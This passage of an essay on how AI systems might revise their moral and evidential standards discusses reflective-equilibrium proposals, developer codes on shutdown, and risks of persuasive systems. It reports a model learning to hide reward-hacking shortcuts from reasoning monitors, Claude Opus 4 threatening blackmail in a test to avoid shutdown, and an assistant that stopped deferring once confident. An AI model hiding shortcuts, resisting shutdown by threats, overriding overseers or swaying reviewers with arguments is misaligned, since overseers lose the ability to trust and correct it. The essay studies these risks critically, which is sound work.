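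An overseer relying on the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

Before training, an open plan to take a shortcut was good evidence that the model would take one. The penalty discouraged the model from writing such plans, but it could avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Similarly, if developers reward a model for writing that it has considered everyone affected, it may learn to write that sentence whether or not it has considered anyone. Demski wanted feedback on the process of reasoning, but written reasoning is only evidence about that process. Google's policy is not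 to penalise what models write in their reasoning, which keeps that evidence more useful but gives up one way of correcting how they reason.

### Alignment as reflective equilibrium

Two philosophical proposals describe how developers and the public might revise an AI system's standards. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) thinks developers already follow something like Rawls's method. The text a model first learns from resembles unexamined moral opinions, and raters' comparisons resemble considered judgments. Written principles and knowledge from other fields serve as background theories, while the model's trained behaviour takes the place of moral principles. Deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour test whether these elements fit together.

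Brophy argues that the main thing missing was revision in both directions. Developers used their written principles to correct a model's answers, but hard cases should also lead them to reconsider the principles. He suggests measuring how well a model's moral judgments fit its principles and various ethical theories, and reviewing the principles, with human oversight, whenever a poor fit persists.

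However, a misfit does not show which side should be revised. Brophy cites a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Nobody took that as a reason to reconsider the principle against blackmail. Developers must also choose which theories to include and how much misfit to tolerate, much as Beisbart, Betz and Brun had to choose the weights in their model. Brophy also calls his measure a possible "moral loss function". If developers trained a model to lower this measure, the model might learn only to sound coherent, as Google's model learned to stop mentioning shortcuts.

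Brophy acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because a company's written principles are instructions and lack the independent support that Daniels required of background theories. He also holds that the designers, not the model, do the reflecting. He therefore recommends that they consult people from different backgrounds and perhaps try several sets of principles.

In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) gives language models a larger part in the reflection. Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own class, race or talents. Nobody can really forget these things, but a language model has no class or childhood, and it has learned from the writings of people in many positions. Neuman suggests it could help people reach wide reflective equilibrium by comparing principles, finding counterexamples and pointing out inconsistent judgments.

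He proposes a check on such a model. Researchers would describe an imaginary society of Orins, Belans and Taves, giving each group a certain income, level of health and so on, and ask the model which policy is just. Then they would replace the invented names with familiar ones, such as those of real races or religions. If the model's answer changes, it is responding to the names. Like the experiments on the order of moral cases, this check can expose an unreliable source without requiring agreement on the right answer.

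Neuman warns that a model may produce a polished compromise where people still disagree, because developers have trained it to sound balanced. Adding neglected voices to its training data requires deciding how much each voice should count, whether by population, expertise, vulnerability or past exclusion. He sees no neutral way to decide, and calls reweighting a model "an act of political philosophy". He would therefore use language models as advisers and leave authority with accountable institutions in which the people affected take part. That seems right, but developers would still have a great deal of influence, since they choose how much each voice counts before anyone consults the model.

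### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic treats ethics as an open field of inquiry. It asks Claude to approach moral questions with the rigour and humility appropriate to unsolved empirical ones, and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other, which is close to reflective equilibrium. Anthropic expects to revise the document, and hopes that if Claude comes to understand some moral question better than people do, it will use legitimate argument to help them understand it better too.

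Claude may inquire freely, disagree openly, and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to stop Anthropic's legitimate processes from retraining it or shutting it down. For now, Anthropic ranks this kind of safety above Claude's broader ethical judgment because training may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing. Anthropic also wants this priority to hold even when Claude is confident in its own judgment. Leo's assistant shows why that matters, since it stopped deferring once it became confident.

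Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than get round the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

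Microsoft and Anthropic agree that a model should not override people's control of it, but Anthropic's document also describes moral inquiry as something the model takes part in. This creates a tension that Microsoft's rules about shutdown and unfinished tasks do not raise by themselves. Claude might conclude, after careful reflection, that Anthropic has given some standard too much weight. It should then say so but still accept a decision to keep the standard. This is consistent, just as a judge can think a law unwise, publish her reasons and still apply it. Unlike Claude, though, the judge can usually resign, and her argument may eventually persuade a legislature that is not her employer.

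### Proposing, arguing and adopting

"A system can revise its standards" might mean that it can propose a revision, argue for one, or adopt one, and these abilities carry quite different risks.

The easiest power to grant an AI system is the power to propose changes to how it learns values. A language model used to analyze thousands of ratings might find that raters reward flattery, or suggest that Leo watches television from habit. Developers could test such a suggestion before changing anything, so a bad one would mostly waste their time. They would still need suggestions from other sources, because a system could influence developers by what it left out.

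A system that only proposed changes would often be of little use, since people need reasons to accept an unfamiliar standard. But arguments can make people's approval less informative. Suppose that reviewers approve 80% of good revisions and 20% of bad ones. If good and bad revisions are equally common, an approved revision has an 80% chance of being good. Now suppose that a very persuasive system gets them to approve 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved revision is good falls to

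0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%,

so their approval tells us almost nothing, although they still make every decision. If the system also gains from certain revisions, the arrangement is riggable, and the reviewers are in the position of the parents whose answers the child could predict.

Developers could reduce this risk by having another system argue the opposite case. They could also ask a separate group of reviewers to judge the evidence without hearing from the system, a practical version of the envelope. If these reviewers disagreed with the group that heard the system's arguments, the developers would have a reason to look more closely before adopting the change, perhaps by applying the tests for improvement that we would apply to a change in a person's standards. The disagreement would not show which group was right, since the group that heard the arguments may have learned something.

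The case for letting a system adopt revisions itself is that the people in charge may have bad standards. If an AI system in 1800 had told West Indian planters to believe the testimony of slaves, they would have refused. We may have blind spots too, and requiring human approval for every change would preserve them. But the planters' system might just as easily have learned its standards from the planters and then become more confident in them. At present, we have no dependable way to distinguish a system with better moral judgment than ours from one whose training has gone wrong, and a system that had adopted a bad standard might approve of it afterwards, as Tom did. It seems better to widen the group of people who decide, which in the planters' case would mean including the slaves.

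A rule against self-modification is not enough to ensure that people decide which standards of evidence an AI system adopts. When one model compares answers and developers train another on the results, the first model's standards can pass to the second without anyone deciding to adopt them. Developers who want to make that decision themselves would have to check a sample of the comparisons against people's judgments, including those of people who do not share the developers' views.
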